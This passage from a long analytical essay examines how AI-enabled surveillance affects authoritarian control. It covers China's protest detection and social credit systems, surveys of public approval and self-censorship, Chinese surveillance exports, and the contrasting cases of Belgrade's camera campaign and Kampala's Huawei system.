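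Local officials and national leaders may also want different thresholds for flagging people. A local official whose career depends on preventing protests has good reason to flag too many, while leaders in Beijing have to deal with any national backlash. Anastasopoulos and Lian predict "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten controls around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosen them.

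The dilemma is much weaker when police already have a suspect or a photograph. In 2019, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had demonstrated alone. He had already protested, so the police did not need to predict whether he would. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule in cases like this. Much of what Chinese police bought in the 2010s was also suited to identifying people from a photograph or finding a known suspect, so Beraja and colleagues' result is compatible with the dilemma.

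### Fear without accurate detection

A government might not care much about wrong flags, because fear can keep people at home even if the software works badly. The chilling effect depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. In the example above, if police can investigate only 2,000 people, an organiser's chance of being investigated is 70% on the strict setting and about 2% on the loose one. She doesn't know either figure, so if she thinks the system identifies everyone, a 2% risk may deter her as much as a 70% risk would.

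Flagging some people wrongly need not weaken this deterrence. If software automatically punished everyone it flagged, the number of officers would no longer matter. On the loose setting, an organiser would have a 99% chance of punishment and anyone else a 1% chance, so staying out of politics would still be much safer. Fear would stop deterring people only if innocent people were punished about as often as protesters, because obeying would then not reduce anyone's risk.

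Anastasopoulos and Lian call the power of fear the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. But they think the bluff is fragile. Frightened people pretend to be loyal, which hides their grievances from the government and from one another. If they then see the system fail, they may lose their fear quickly.

Beraja and colleagues' findings are consistent with fear keeping people from protesting. In MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, Beraja describes the technology as "effective in chilling unrest". But their data cannot show whether people stayed at home because they were afraid or because police had already detained the organisers. New cameras did not reduce unrest on their own, which counts against the idea that the sight of a camera was enough to deter people. It seems that police also had to be able to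 identify people, or at least that residents had to believe they could.

### The White Paper protests

The end of China's zero-covid policy is a test of how far fear can restrain people who share a grievance. Under the policy, an app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people received red codes with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about a banking scandal.

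In October 2022, banners criticising the controls and the country's leader appeared on a bridge in Beijing. On 24 November, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue. Protests followed in several cities. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. On 7 December, the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

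The protests show that fear does not always deter people. They demonstrated openly in cities full of cameras, presumably knowing that police might identify them. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that surveillance designed to find individuals worked poorly against a mass response to a shared frustration. This is consistent with *AI-tocracy*. Even taken at face value, the paper's main estimate implies that face recognition removes only a quarter of the additional unrest that favourable weather brings, and a nationwide lockdown gives people a much stronger reason to protest than dry weather does.

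The case is a poorer test of the calibration dilemma. Wrong red codes did cause resentment, but a more accurate app would not have prevented the lockdowns, which confined everyone in a building or district regardless of their individual codes. Nor would it have prevented the misuse of codes in Henan, which appears to have been deliberate rather than a prediction error.

It is also unclear how much the protests contributed to the retreat. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that it came amid mounting economic and administrative strain. The omicron variant spread so easily that China was recording its highest daily infection numbers in late November, despite the controls. The government had already shortened quarantine and relaxed some other rules on 11 November, two weeks before the protests. The protests may well have hastened a change that was coming anyway, but one national episode is not enough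 to tell by how much. Beraja and colleagues, by contrast, could compare many prefectures over several years.

The government's concessions were also limited. It ended most covid restrictions but kept the camera network, which it is now upgrading. It also suppressed discussion of the protests and punished some participants. Police can find demonstrators through phone records or informers as well as cameras, so these punishments do not prove that face recognition worked. But they show that when a crowd is too large to stop on the night, its members may still be vulnerable afterwards, when police can look for them one at a time.

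After the 2022 protests, Iran's government installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women continued to defy it. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979 in January 2026, and the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. Cameras could not put down the protests, and Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that authoritarian governments still depend on enforcers, who can shirk, defect or disobey. Chinese police departments that hired fewer officers after buying face recognition may have saved money in quiet years, but they have fewer people to send when crowds gather in several cities at once.

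## Social credit in China and why people approve of it

Open protest against surveillance is rare in China, and surveys suggest that most people there approve of the country's social credit systems. In a large online survey in 2018, 80% of respondents said they approved of the systems and 1% said they disapproved. These figures may overstate willing acceptance, because many respondents knew little about the systems and criticising government policy in China can be risky.

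### Four kinds of record and no single score

The government first promoted social credit as a way to regulate markets. In 2007, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Some Opinions Concerning the Construction of a Social Credit System* (translated by DigiChina), which linked credit records to improving the market economy. A plan for 2014 to 2020 was much broader. According to AcaWiki's summary of his work, *China's Social Credit System*, the legal scholar Rogier Creemers sees the fundamental aim as behavioural control, with the state monitoring people and organisations so that they automatically face the consequences of what they do.

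In practice, different bodies run separate systems:

- Courts keep a blacklist of people and companies that ignore valid rulings. Until they settle their debts or fines, they face limits on luxury travel and expensive purchases, according to ChoZan's *China’s Social Credit System in 2025*, a consultancy's guide. In some places, public screens have shown debtors' faces when they are nearby, as The China Story's *Schemes, Dreams and Nightmares* recounts.
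- Regulators keep compliance records on businesses. A firm that they class as seriously dishonest can lose access to government funds and tax incentives.
- City governments run local pilots, which reward people on "redlists" and penalise people on blacklists.
- Companies run commercial scores. The best known is Sesame Credit, from Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. A high score can let someone rent things without a deposit.

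China has no single rating that determines how others treat a person, although Western media have often compared social credit to "Nosedive", a *Black Mirror* episode in which everyone has one. By 2018, 43 cities had pilots with differing practices, and most local systems shared data between offices and made little use of advanced algorithms, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, a research brief from Stanford University. Courts blacklist debtors for ignoring rulings, which requires no prediction by AI. The commercial scores depend more on algorithms, but the companies have not disclosed how they calculate them. Surveys about social credit are therefore mostly evidence of how people feel about institutions recording and scoring their behaviour, with or without AI.

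Although China has no single social credit score, local penalties can keep people off trains or out of good schools and government jobs. At least ten local governments have written rules for punishing people who protest or who petition higher authorities with complaints about officials.

### The law in 2025 and 2026

On 31 March 2025, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of China's State Council published a guideline with 23 measures. It calls for unified rules and a social credit system that covers "all types of entities". Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) reports that the rules still do not provide for the universal score of popular imagination, and that they focus on whether businesses can be trusted to honour their transactions. *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* (Interesse, 2025) describes wider use of blacklists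 in industries such as property, internet services and energy.

China now plans a more unified assessment of companies. In spring 2026, the State Council's General Office released a plan to gradually combine public credit evaluations with those made by the market, according to Lexis China's *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026). Backer's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) notes that the plan also concerns Chinese enterprises along their production chains abroad.

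These are instructions to officials, not statutes. National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates the State Council's legislative plan for 2026, which lists 14 bills for submission to the national legislature, none of them on social credit. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国人大常委会下周二开会* (2026) also lists no social credit bill on the proposed agenda for the legislature's August session.

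### Kostka's survey

Genia Kostka, a professor of Chinese politics at Freie Universität Berlin, published the first survey of public opinion on social credit. She summarises it in *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, an article for MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. The 2,209 respondents, surveyed between February and April 2018, matched China's internet users aged 14 to 65 in age, gender and region. About half strongly approved of social credit systems, another 30% somewhat approved, and 19% neither approved nor disapproved.

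Respondents knew the commercial systems much better than the government ones. More than 80% had used a commercial score, but only 7% said they were part of a local government pilot. Yet 43% lived in a place with a pilot, and only 11% of those people knew about it. That 11% is just under 5% of all respondents, so about a third of the 7% seem to have lived somewhere without a pilot, unless Kostka's list of 42 pilots was incomplete.

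The 80% approval rate is weak evidence of support for the government systems. Most respondents had used an app that offered perks, and most people in pilot cities did not know that their local government was running a social credit system.

### Telling people about repression

Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested whether people would still approve of social credit if they knew more about it. In 2019, they surveyed 750 students at three elite universities and randomly divided them into four groups. One group read about social credit keeping order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about its use for repression, such as punishing someone who had criticised the government. A third read about both, and the control group read about neither.

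Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Information about repression lowered it by about 0.9 points (12%), while information about keeping order did not raise it. The drop was larger among students who got their news only from state media. This fits how state media cover social credit. Of 646 items on the subject from three major outlets, only 2.8% were negative, and just one of those mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence.

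Participants received the information at random, so the experiment shows that it reduced support. But average support fell by only 0.9 points, to about 6.6 out of 10, so a lack of information does not explain most of the support. Students at elite universities may also react differently from other people, and reading a short text is a much weaker experience than seeing a friend lose a job for complaining.

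### Newer surveys on cameras and phones

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran similar experiments in March and April 2023 with two samples of Chinese internet users (1,049 and 1,084 people). Everyone read that digital surveillance helps catch criminals and control disease. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor everyone, to suppress dissent, or both. Chen and Zhan based these texts on cases that Chinese state media had reported, including the misuse of health codes against bank customers.

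Respondents then rated four measures from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). The right-hand column compares people who had read about both monitoring and repression with people who had read only about the benefits.

| Measure | Average support | Difference after reading about monitoring and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | About 3.35 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | About 3.30 | −0.14 |
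| Tracking phone locations | About 2.7 | −0.27 |
| Analysing messages, searches and purchases on phones | About 2.2 | −0.22 |

Respondents' support depended much more on what the state was monitoring than on what they had just read. They supported cameras even when they knew about repression, but leaned against the analysis of phone use even when they had read only about its benefits.

A larger experiment found that attitudes to surveillance also depend on whether people feel personally targeted. For *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka asked 4,507 people in June and July 2023 to imagine being a character called Xiao Zhang. In some versions of the story, Xiao Zhang discovers that cameras record everyone in public. In others, Xiao Zhang discovers that the authorities are recording his or her own payments, journeys and chats. Attitudes generally worsened more when the surveillance was personal.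 Interviewees expressed indifference to street cameras and disgust at the monitoring of private messages. One said of cameras that "only criminals will mind".

Neither study covered social credit, so they don't change Kostka's 80% figure for 2018. But they make it harder to believe that Chinese people simply don't care about privacy, an assumption that MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) found to be common in Western discussions.

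### China compared with three democracies

Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel surveyed internet users in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about face recognition. Acceptance was highest in China and lowest in Germany. Guo and Kostka report that the three researchers also found that privacy concerns reduce acceptance more when people feel personally affected than when they think the technology targets others. That fits the Chinese results on cameras and phones.

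*Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) examines people who reject face recognition, contact-tracing apps or social credit. They made up at most about 10% of respondents in China, about 20% in the United Kingdom and the United States, and about 30% in Germany. Living in a democracy does not by itself make most people object. But opponents in Germany can go to court or vote for a party that shares their view, so a minority there may achieve more than a similar minority in China.

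### Do people approve because they benefit?

Kostka attributes this approval to the benefits people get from social credit. Wealthier, better-educated and urban respondents approved the most, although other research suggests that such people are more politically liberal and might be expected to object. They are also the most likely to use deposit-free rentals and fast hotel check-in. High scorers could get loans in a country where many households had struggled to borrow.

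Social credit also has shared benefits. After repeated food scandals, a Shanghai app let people check whether a restaurant complied with safety rules, and 72% of respondents said a company's credit assessment influenced what they bought. Kostka wrote for Good Authority, a political science website, that 76% saw a lack of trust in Chinese society as a problem. Xu and colleagues found that people who trusted others less supported social credit more. *Social media, fear, and support for state surveillance* reports that news on social media makes people more fearful in general, which increases their demand for state control. Such support could be sincere and still depend on alarming news.

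SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, which summarises research by the sociologist Chuncheng Liu, reports that party members are less supportive of social credit than other people. This may be because their ties to the state bring extra scrutiny without enough influence to avoid it. Chen and Zhan also found party members less supportive of cameras. If loyalty to the government were the main reason for approval, party members should be the most supportive. People seem to judge these systems partly by the burdens the systems place on them.

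The evidence that benefits lead people to approve of social credit is suggestive, but no study randomly assigned those benefits. Concern for safety is also only a partial explanation. In Chen and Zhan's data, people who worried about their personal safety were more supportive of cameras in public places but less supportive of the state analysing phone use.

### Do they trust the government?

People who trusted the government more were also more supportive of all four of Chen and Zhan's measures, including the two that involved phones. Similarly, in Kostka's comparison, people who lacked trust in their government were more likely to be digital doubters. This pattern seems plausible, because someone who expects officials to use data only against fraudsters has little reason to object to them having it.

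However, the Chinese correlation between trust and support could arise because some people hide their views. Someone who dislikes both the government and its cameras may, out of caution, tell a survey that they trust the government and support the cameras. Enough such answers would make reported trust and support rise together even if trust had no effect on support. The comparison with democracies makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because people in Germany have much less reason to hide their distrust.

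### Do they know what they are approving of?

The experiments show that approval depends partly on ignorance of repression. Most people will never encounter this repression themselves, because the systems are used against only a few people at a time. But ignorance doesn't fully explain approval. In *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) points out that surveillance is a conspicuous part of daily life in China. In *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*, a report for the German political foundation FES, Kostka found that most of her respondents were convinced the intelligence services could already see their data.

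People who believe this have little reason to oppose social credit on privacy grounds, because they think blocking it would not protect their privacy. If they like the perks, they will show up in surveys as approving. But they may also have given up on privacy from the state, in which case they are accommodating the system because they have no way to refuse it.

### Are they afraid to answer honestly?

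People sometimes hide their real opinion because expressing it could get them into trouble, which researchers call preference falsification. Kostka acknowledges that it may have raised her 80% approval figure. The 19% who gave neutral answers may also include people who disapproved. Chen and Zhan left out a neutral option because respondents may use it to avoid a sensitive question.

A list experiment can estimate how many people are hiding their views. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy watching sport", and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". People say only how many statements they agree with, never which ones. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the extra 0.6 means that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement.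 If 80% of people say they agree when asked directly, direct questions overstate support by 20 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in an online survey in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by 16 to 22 points. Guo and Kostka (2025), reviewing similar experiments, give a range of 4% to 28%. These experiments measured support for the government or trust in it, and Guo and Kostka still recommended list experiments as a next step for research on digital control. Their own study could not measure the total bias, but it found that people were 4.9% more positive about real policies than about fictional ones, which may be a sign of caution.

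As a rough guide, if the bias for social credit were also 16 to 22 points, Kostka's 80% approval would fall to between 58% and 64%, and a bias of 28 points would reduce it to 52%. A majority would still approve, but the reported 1% disapproval would be a serious underestimate.

Self-censorship also weakens two of the findings above. Robinson and Tannenberg found it most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. Wealthy city dwellers were among the most approving in Kostka's survey, so some of their reported approval may reflect caution. The shares of doubters in China and Germany differ by about 20 points, roughly the size of the bias Robinson and Tannenberg measured. They warn that comparisons between democracies and autocracies can mislead if people in only one of them self-censor.

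Other evidence suggests that fear is not the main explanation. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) mentions experiments in which Chinese respondents' answers were no more politically correct when they heard that the Communist Party was connected to the survey. Many of Chen and Zhan's respondents were willing to oppose phone monitoring. In a 2015 survey that *Making the List* cites, 86.7% of respondents said they trusted the national government, but only 63.7% said they trusted local government. People evidently criticise some things, though local officials and phone monitoring may be safer to criticise than the national leadership.

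Fear could also hide some of the effect of information. Reading that the state punishes critics may make respondents like social credit less, but also make them more careful about saying so. Guo and Kostka think their experiment probably underestimates how much people's attitudes worsened.

Benefits and trust probably account for much of the approval, since a majority remains even after a large correction for self-censorship. Lack of information makes that majority bigger and less secure. But nobody has measured all four influences in the same survey, so the share of the 80% that each explains is unknown.

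### Approval as consent in scenarios

An 80% approval rate does not show that the public has consented, so it does not justify leaving resistance out of a scenario. People consent only if they know what they are agreeing to and can refuse without being punished. Most residents of the pilot cities in 2018 did not know about the pilots, and no resident could opt out of a court or government blacklist.

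Scenarios should therefore record approval separately from whether people understand the system and can refuse it. Suppose surveys show the same 80% approval of a scoring system in two countries. In the first, newspapers report the system's abuses and anyone can leave it, so a scandal may lower approval and lead people to quit. In the second, state media praise the system and nobody can leave it. Censors there may suppress the scandal, and the system can continue even if approval falls.

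A scenario also needs to treat public opinion on each kind of surveillance separately. In China, people accept street cameras but are much less happy about the state reading their phones, so an AI system that analyses private chats could meet opposition even from people who trust the government and accept the cameras.

Xu and colleagues told students that social credit could punish critics of the government, and on average the students still rated it well above the middle of the scale. It would therefore be wrong to assume that approval is fake and will collapse once people learn the truth. Hidden opposition could still surface quickly if people lose their fear, as Anastasopoulos and Lian argue. The surveys don't show how likely that is, because they record what people tell a researcher and not what they would do if refusing were safe.

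## Surveillance exports and Belgrade's refusal

Chinese companies also sell surveillance technology abroad. In RAND's Authoritarian Advantage scenario, such sales bring China influence and help other governments find dissidents. China may be driving the existing trade by promoting its technology to governments that would otherwise have managed without it, or governments that want more control may be seeking it out. If China is driving the trade, restricting its exports could slow the spread of authoritarianism. If the buyers are driving it, those who lose one supplier will look for another, and resistance has to come mostly from inside the buying country.

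### Who buys from whom

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), by the same economists as *AI-tocracy*, compiles 1,636 international deals for face recognition and similar surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. The economists started with the 1,300 sources cited in a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and found that only 313 described an actual deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies in that report and of the 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database. Software picked out likely deals, and a person checked each one.

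China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Together they account for less than a third of the total. The researchers know the price of only about 5% of the deals, so the counts measure how often countries traded but not how much they bought. Some buyers were private companies.

The main analysis covers the 100 largest economies and divides them by their score on Polity, a scale of how democratic a country is. The average numbers of deals per country were:

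| Supplier | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much overall, partly because they are richer. Even autocracies and weak democracies made about three quarters of their deals with suppliers outside China.

This is consistent with the paper's claim that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, because that claim is relative to other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. After adjusting for national income and distance, an autocracy or weak democracy is 3.8 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to buy those other technologies from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap is 3.3 points smaller, so autocracies and weak democracies are almost as likely as mature democracies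 to buy it.

Autocracies and weak democracies are about 22 percentage points more likely than comparable mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. China's other advanced exports don't show this pattern, and American surveillance AI exports show no measurable bias toward either group.

### Buying after unrest

Beraja and colleagues also compared each country with itself over time. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, its chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by about 7 percentage points, or by 9 to 10 points after further adjustments. The chance did not rise two years before the unrest or in the two years after it. In years of higher unrest, mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI, and autocracies and weak democracies did not buy more surveillance AI from the United States.

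The 7-point estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the adjusted estimates are borderline. "Unrest" is also defined very broadly here, to include investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

### Promotion or demand

China specialises in surveillance AI partly because government subsidies and police contracts help its AI companies grow. This explains why China has so much surveillance AI to sell, but not why autocracies buy it.

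There is little evidence that China pushes surveillance AI on the countries that buy it. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy the technology from China. Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction did not rise in years of unrest either, so the purchases do not seem to result from China paying more attention to countries in trouble. But the data cannot show whether Beijing quietly subsidises AI exports to friendly autocracies, or whether Chinese products are simply better at political control.

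American companies' reluctance to sell might also have left the market to China. Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google have announced bans on some such sales, the first in 2018. Looking only at deals from before 2018, the researchers still found that China's exports favoured less democratic countries, though less strongly.

The timing of the purchases supports the demand explanation, because it suggests that governments buy when they feel threatened. They also import more Chinese weapons at such times, and countries with little AI investment of their own bought more from China. But promotion would produce the same timing if Chinese salespeople approached governments facing protests. On balance, the evidence favours demand, but mainly because researchers have been able to test that explanation more directly.

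### Whether imports weaken democracy

Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest had larger declines in election quality between the mid-2000s and about 2020. This measure covers fairness, media bias, violence and the presence of monitors. Mature democracies that bought the technology showed no such decline.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused the decline, because they think a government moving towards tighter control may both buy cameras and harass the opposition. Their results for American technology support this reading. Purchases from the United States in years of high unrest were associated with a decline of about the same size, although that estimate is less precise. If Chinese products were spreading Chinese institutions, American products should not have the same association.

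They also counted transitions to democracy. Of the 21 countries that imported more than the median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. Six transitions are too few to show much, because if they had been spread at random among the 44 countries, the heavier importers would have had one or none about 11% of the time.

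### Suppliers based in democracies

Buyers have many alternatives to China. In 2017, the Japanese company NEC supplied Georgia's interior ministry with live face recognition for 400 cameras in Tbilisi and other cities, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition solution implemented in cities across Georgia*. Krstić's *'Veoma zabrinjavajuće': Novi nalazi HRW o potencijalnom uvozu špijunskih softvera u Srbiju* reports Human Rights Watch's finding that Bulgaria, an EU member, licensed exports of surveillance equipment to Serbia and other countries with a documented record of spying on government critics.

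Democracies also use the technology at home. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) quotes Carnegie's finding that 51% of advanced democracies deployed AI surveillance systems, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Owning a system is therefore a poor guide to how a government uses it. Two capitals that bought their systems from the same Chinese company, Huawei, illustrate this.

### The campaign against Belgrade's cameras

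In 2019, Serbia's interior minister and police director announced plans to install, within two years, 1,000 cameras that could recognise faces and number plates. The SHARE Foundation, a digital rights organisation in Belgrade, asked the interior ministry for the purchasing documents. The ministry replied that they were all confidential, although Huawei had published a case study about its work in Serbia on its website.

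SHARE then led a campaign called Hiljade kamera ("Thousands of Cameras"), which combined research and advocacy with a crowdsourced map of the cameras (Statewatch, 2020). By July 2021, activists had located at least 1,200 cameras, according to Euronews (2021). The authorities insisted that the cameras were used only for ordinary traffic and crime work and that no face recognition was active.

The campaign's best argument was legal. An organisation that plans risky uses of personal data may have to write an impact assessment explaining why it needs the data and how it will protect people's rights. The interior ministry wrote one for the cameras, and Statewatch's *Serbia* reports that SHARE and two other groups published a detailed analysis concluding that the assessment did not meet the legal conditions. The country's data protection commissioner found no legal basis for using the cameras,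 according to IAPP's *Serbian government's facial recognition rollout draws privacy backlash*. By May 2021, the commissioner's opinion and pressure from civil society seemed to have stalled face recognition, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Biometrics in Belgrade* (2021), which warned that the ministry could switch it on at any time.

The government then drafted the missing law. In August 2021, the ministry published a draft police law that would have allowed biometric surveillance of public spaces. "They first bought the equipment and then tried to legalize it," SHARE's director of technology told RFE/RL. The interior minister, Aleksandar Vulin, withdrew the draft on 23 September. Reclaim Your Face's *Serbia withdraws a proposed Biometric Surveillance Bill following national and international pressure* calls the withdrawal a key victory for SHARE.

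A second draft followed in December 2022. It would have let police search live footage for faces at chosen locations or for chosen people, and search old recordings to identify someone or trace their movements, according to SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws*. The government withdrew this draft too later that month, after two public hearings, and promised broad consultations, according to EDRi's *Serbia* (2023). In January 2023, the prime minister met civil society groups about the provisions they had criticised, but Global Voices' *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023) predicted that a new draft would appear when it was politically convenient.

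Most of these accounts come from the campaigners or their allies, who have reason to credit their own work. Still, the government twice abandoned a law during public debate on it, which is hard to explain without the opposition the debate revealed.

The ministry put a third draft, which does not mention biometric technology, to public debate from 3 to 24 April 2026. *Joint Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026), from the National Convention on the European Union, a coalition of groups that follows Serbia's accession talks, objects to much else in it. The draft has almost 300 articles, and holidays left the public 14 working days to read them. It would allow police to restrict movement and assembly for extended periods without adequate oversight by judges. The government also had a financial reason to pass the law quickly. To get access to EU funds, Serbia had promised to pass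 a new police law by June 2025, and a one-year grace period was due to end in June 2026.

### What the ministry installed anyway

The campaign prevented the government from legalising face recognition, but it did not stop cameras from being installed. Belgrade already had thousands of them by early 2023, and the campaign may not have kept out the face recognition software either.

In June 2026, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) reported that the interior ministry had bought and installed two face recognition programs, NEC's NeoFace Watch and the Russian FindFace. The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026), which relays the report, attributes this to one anonymous source in the ministry, and the ministry did not comment. Some earlier evidence supports the claim. The ministry's 2019 purchasing plan listed an NEC face recognition system, although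 no tender ever appeared. Researchers found a FindFace server in Serbia that same year, and a year later a founder of the company behind FindFace named Serbia as a country where it had clients. If the source is right, the government may have been buying the software while telling the public it had none.

This would mean that dropping biometrics from the third draft was a smaller concession than it looked. Money.bg's *Биг Брадър край България* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of the BIRN report, quotes Ana Toskić of Partners Serbia, one of the groups that had criticised the impact assessment. She argues that the ministry knows no institution is able or willing to supervise it, so it runs less risk by using a forbidden technology than by trying to regulate it. SHARE had good reason to oppose a law that permitted mass surveillance. But without any law, nobody has to record who searched for whose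 face, and citizens have little to base a court case on.

Hundreds of Serbian institutions bought more than 1,000 pieces of surveillance equipment in five years, including cameras with face recognition, according to BIRN research summarised in Krstarica's *Mreža sistema za prepoznavanje lica, glasa i registarskih tablica se širi*. The true number is higher, because the interior ministry, the army and the intelligence agencies buy under separate rules. Privacy International's *Serbia’s Expanding Surveillance Network Raises Privacy and Legal Concerns* notes that schools, hospitals and public transport now use such technologies with little regulation. Hundreds of small contracts are much harder for a campaign to contest than one large contract in the capital.

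### The protests of 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, a concrete canopy at Novi Sad's railway station collapsed and killed 16 people. Hundreds of thousands of Serbians joined protests over the following months, demanding accountability and early elections. According to Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2026), police arrested or charged more than 1,600 people in July and August 2025.

The best-documented surveillance of the protest movement involved phones. Amnesty found that authorities had called activists in for "informational interviews", unlocked their phones by force, copied the data and in some cases installed spyware. Police unlocked one student protester's phone with a tool from Cellebrite, an Israeli company. The spyware attacks have continued. SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia* links to the foundation's finding that spyware had targeted at least 14 people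 since the start of 2026, including students and a member of parliament.

It is less clear whether police used face recognition on the crowds. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega's *Срещу протестиращи в Сърбия и Грузия се използват китайски системи за лицево разпознаване* (2026) relays BIRN's account of two students whom plain-clothes police stopped in their car shortly after a mass protest in June 2025. An officer addressed one of them by her full name and said she did not need to show her identity card. Police could have got her name from face recognition software or from old-fashioned surveillance, since the students had earlier noticed two people filming them from a bench near their faculty.

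The institutions that had slowed the introduction of cameras did little about phone spyware. Prosecutors opened a case in February 2025 after a group of NGOs filed a complaint. The complaint now covers seven people, but police have interviewed only two of them. In December 2025, the data protection commissioner reported that "no unauthorised or unlawful processing of personal data has taken place" and decided against further inspections. Amnesty International concludes that Serbia has virtually no independent oversight of surveillance. Spyware is also harder for the public to notice than cameras. Volunteers could photograph a camera on a lamp post, and a draft law has to go through a public debate, but phone spyware usually comes to light only when an expert examines the device.

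### Kampala

Uganda bought its cameras from Huawei under a classified contract, and police confirmed in 2019 that the government had paid at least $126 million, according to a Quartz Africa article in the AI Incident Database. Biometric Update's *Uganda invests $126M in CCTV with facial biometrics from Huawei* reports that about 2,500 of the 3,200 cameras planned for greater Kampala were in place by August 2019. Police said the system would cut crime. They also planned to connect it to tax, identity and immigration records, according to Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda*.

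Ingrid Turinawe, a leader of Uganda's largest opposition party, called the CCTV cameras "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us" in BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). In the same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials break into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a pop star turned opposition politician. Huawei called the allegations unfounded.

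On 18 November 2020, two months before a general election, security forces arrested Wine, and protests broke out. The security forces killed 54 people, and a year later the victims still had no justice, according to Human Rights Watch's *One Year Later, No Justice for Victims of Uganda’s Lethal Clampdown* (2021). Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020) reported that, soon after the protests began, the government announced it would use camera footage to find the "rioters". Police later confirmed that they had used images from the system in tracking down more than 836 suspects, according to Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses*.

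This confirms that police used the cameras against people who protested over the arrest of an opposition leader. It does not show how many of the 836 people the software recognised. Officers can also compare footage with photographs themselves, and the Kampala Post mentions that detained protesters were helping to identify others.

### Comparing the two cities

| | Belgrade | Kampala |
|---|---|---|
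| Legal footing | The data protection commissioner found no legal basis; the government twice failed to create one | Classified contract and little effective regulation |
| Outside pressure | EU candidate; European campaign groups supported SHARE | No comparable prospect of membership to lose |
| Organised opposition | A specialist campaign from 2019, which mapped cameras and analysed legal documents | Opposition politicians objected, but they were themselves targets of the police |
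| Timing | Five years between the first cameras and the mass protests | Just over a year between the installation of most cameras and the crackdown, with an election close |
| Known use against protesters | Phone hacking; face recognition suspected but unproven | Camera images used to trace hundreds of suspects |

Outside pressure on Serbia was weaker than the table may suggest. In 2020, Serbia's president signed an agreement in Washington that was meant to keep out "unverified" technology suppliers. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition vendor Huawei digs deeper into strategic Serbia* calls the agreement toothless, and Huawei opened an innovation centre in Belgrade soon after the signing, according to Manojlović's *Srbija i Huawei*. In 2023, Serbia also used EU funds to update the ministry's fingerprint and face identification system from Papilon, a Russian company already under American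 sanctions, according to Radio Evropa e Lirë's *Serbia blen me fonde të BE-së teknologji nga kompania e sanksionuar ruse*.

Both cities bought from Huawei, so the supplier did not determine the outcome. The cities differ in legal footing, outside pressure, organised opposition and timing, but the comparison cannot show which of these factors, alone or in combination, explains the different outcomes. Factors missing from the table, such as how readily each government shoots at crowds, could also matter. The factors may also depend on one another. SHARE's legal argument needed a commissioner willing to publish an unwelcome opinion, and the opinion might have had less effect if nobody had campaigned on it.

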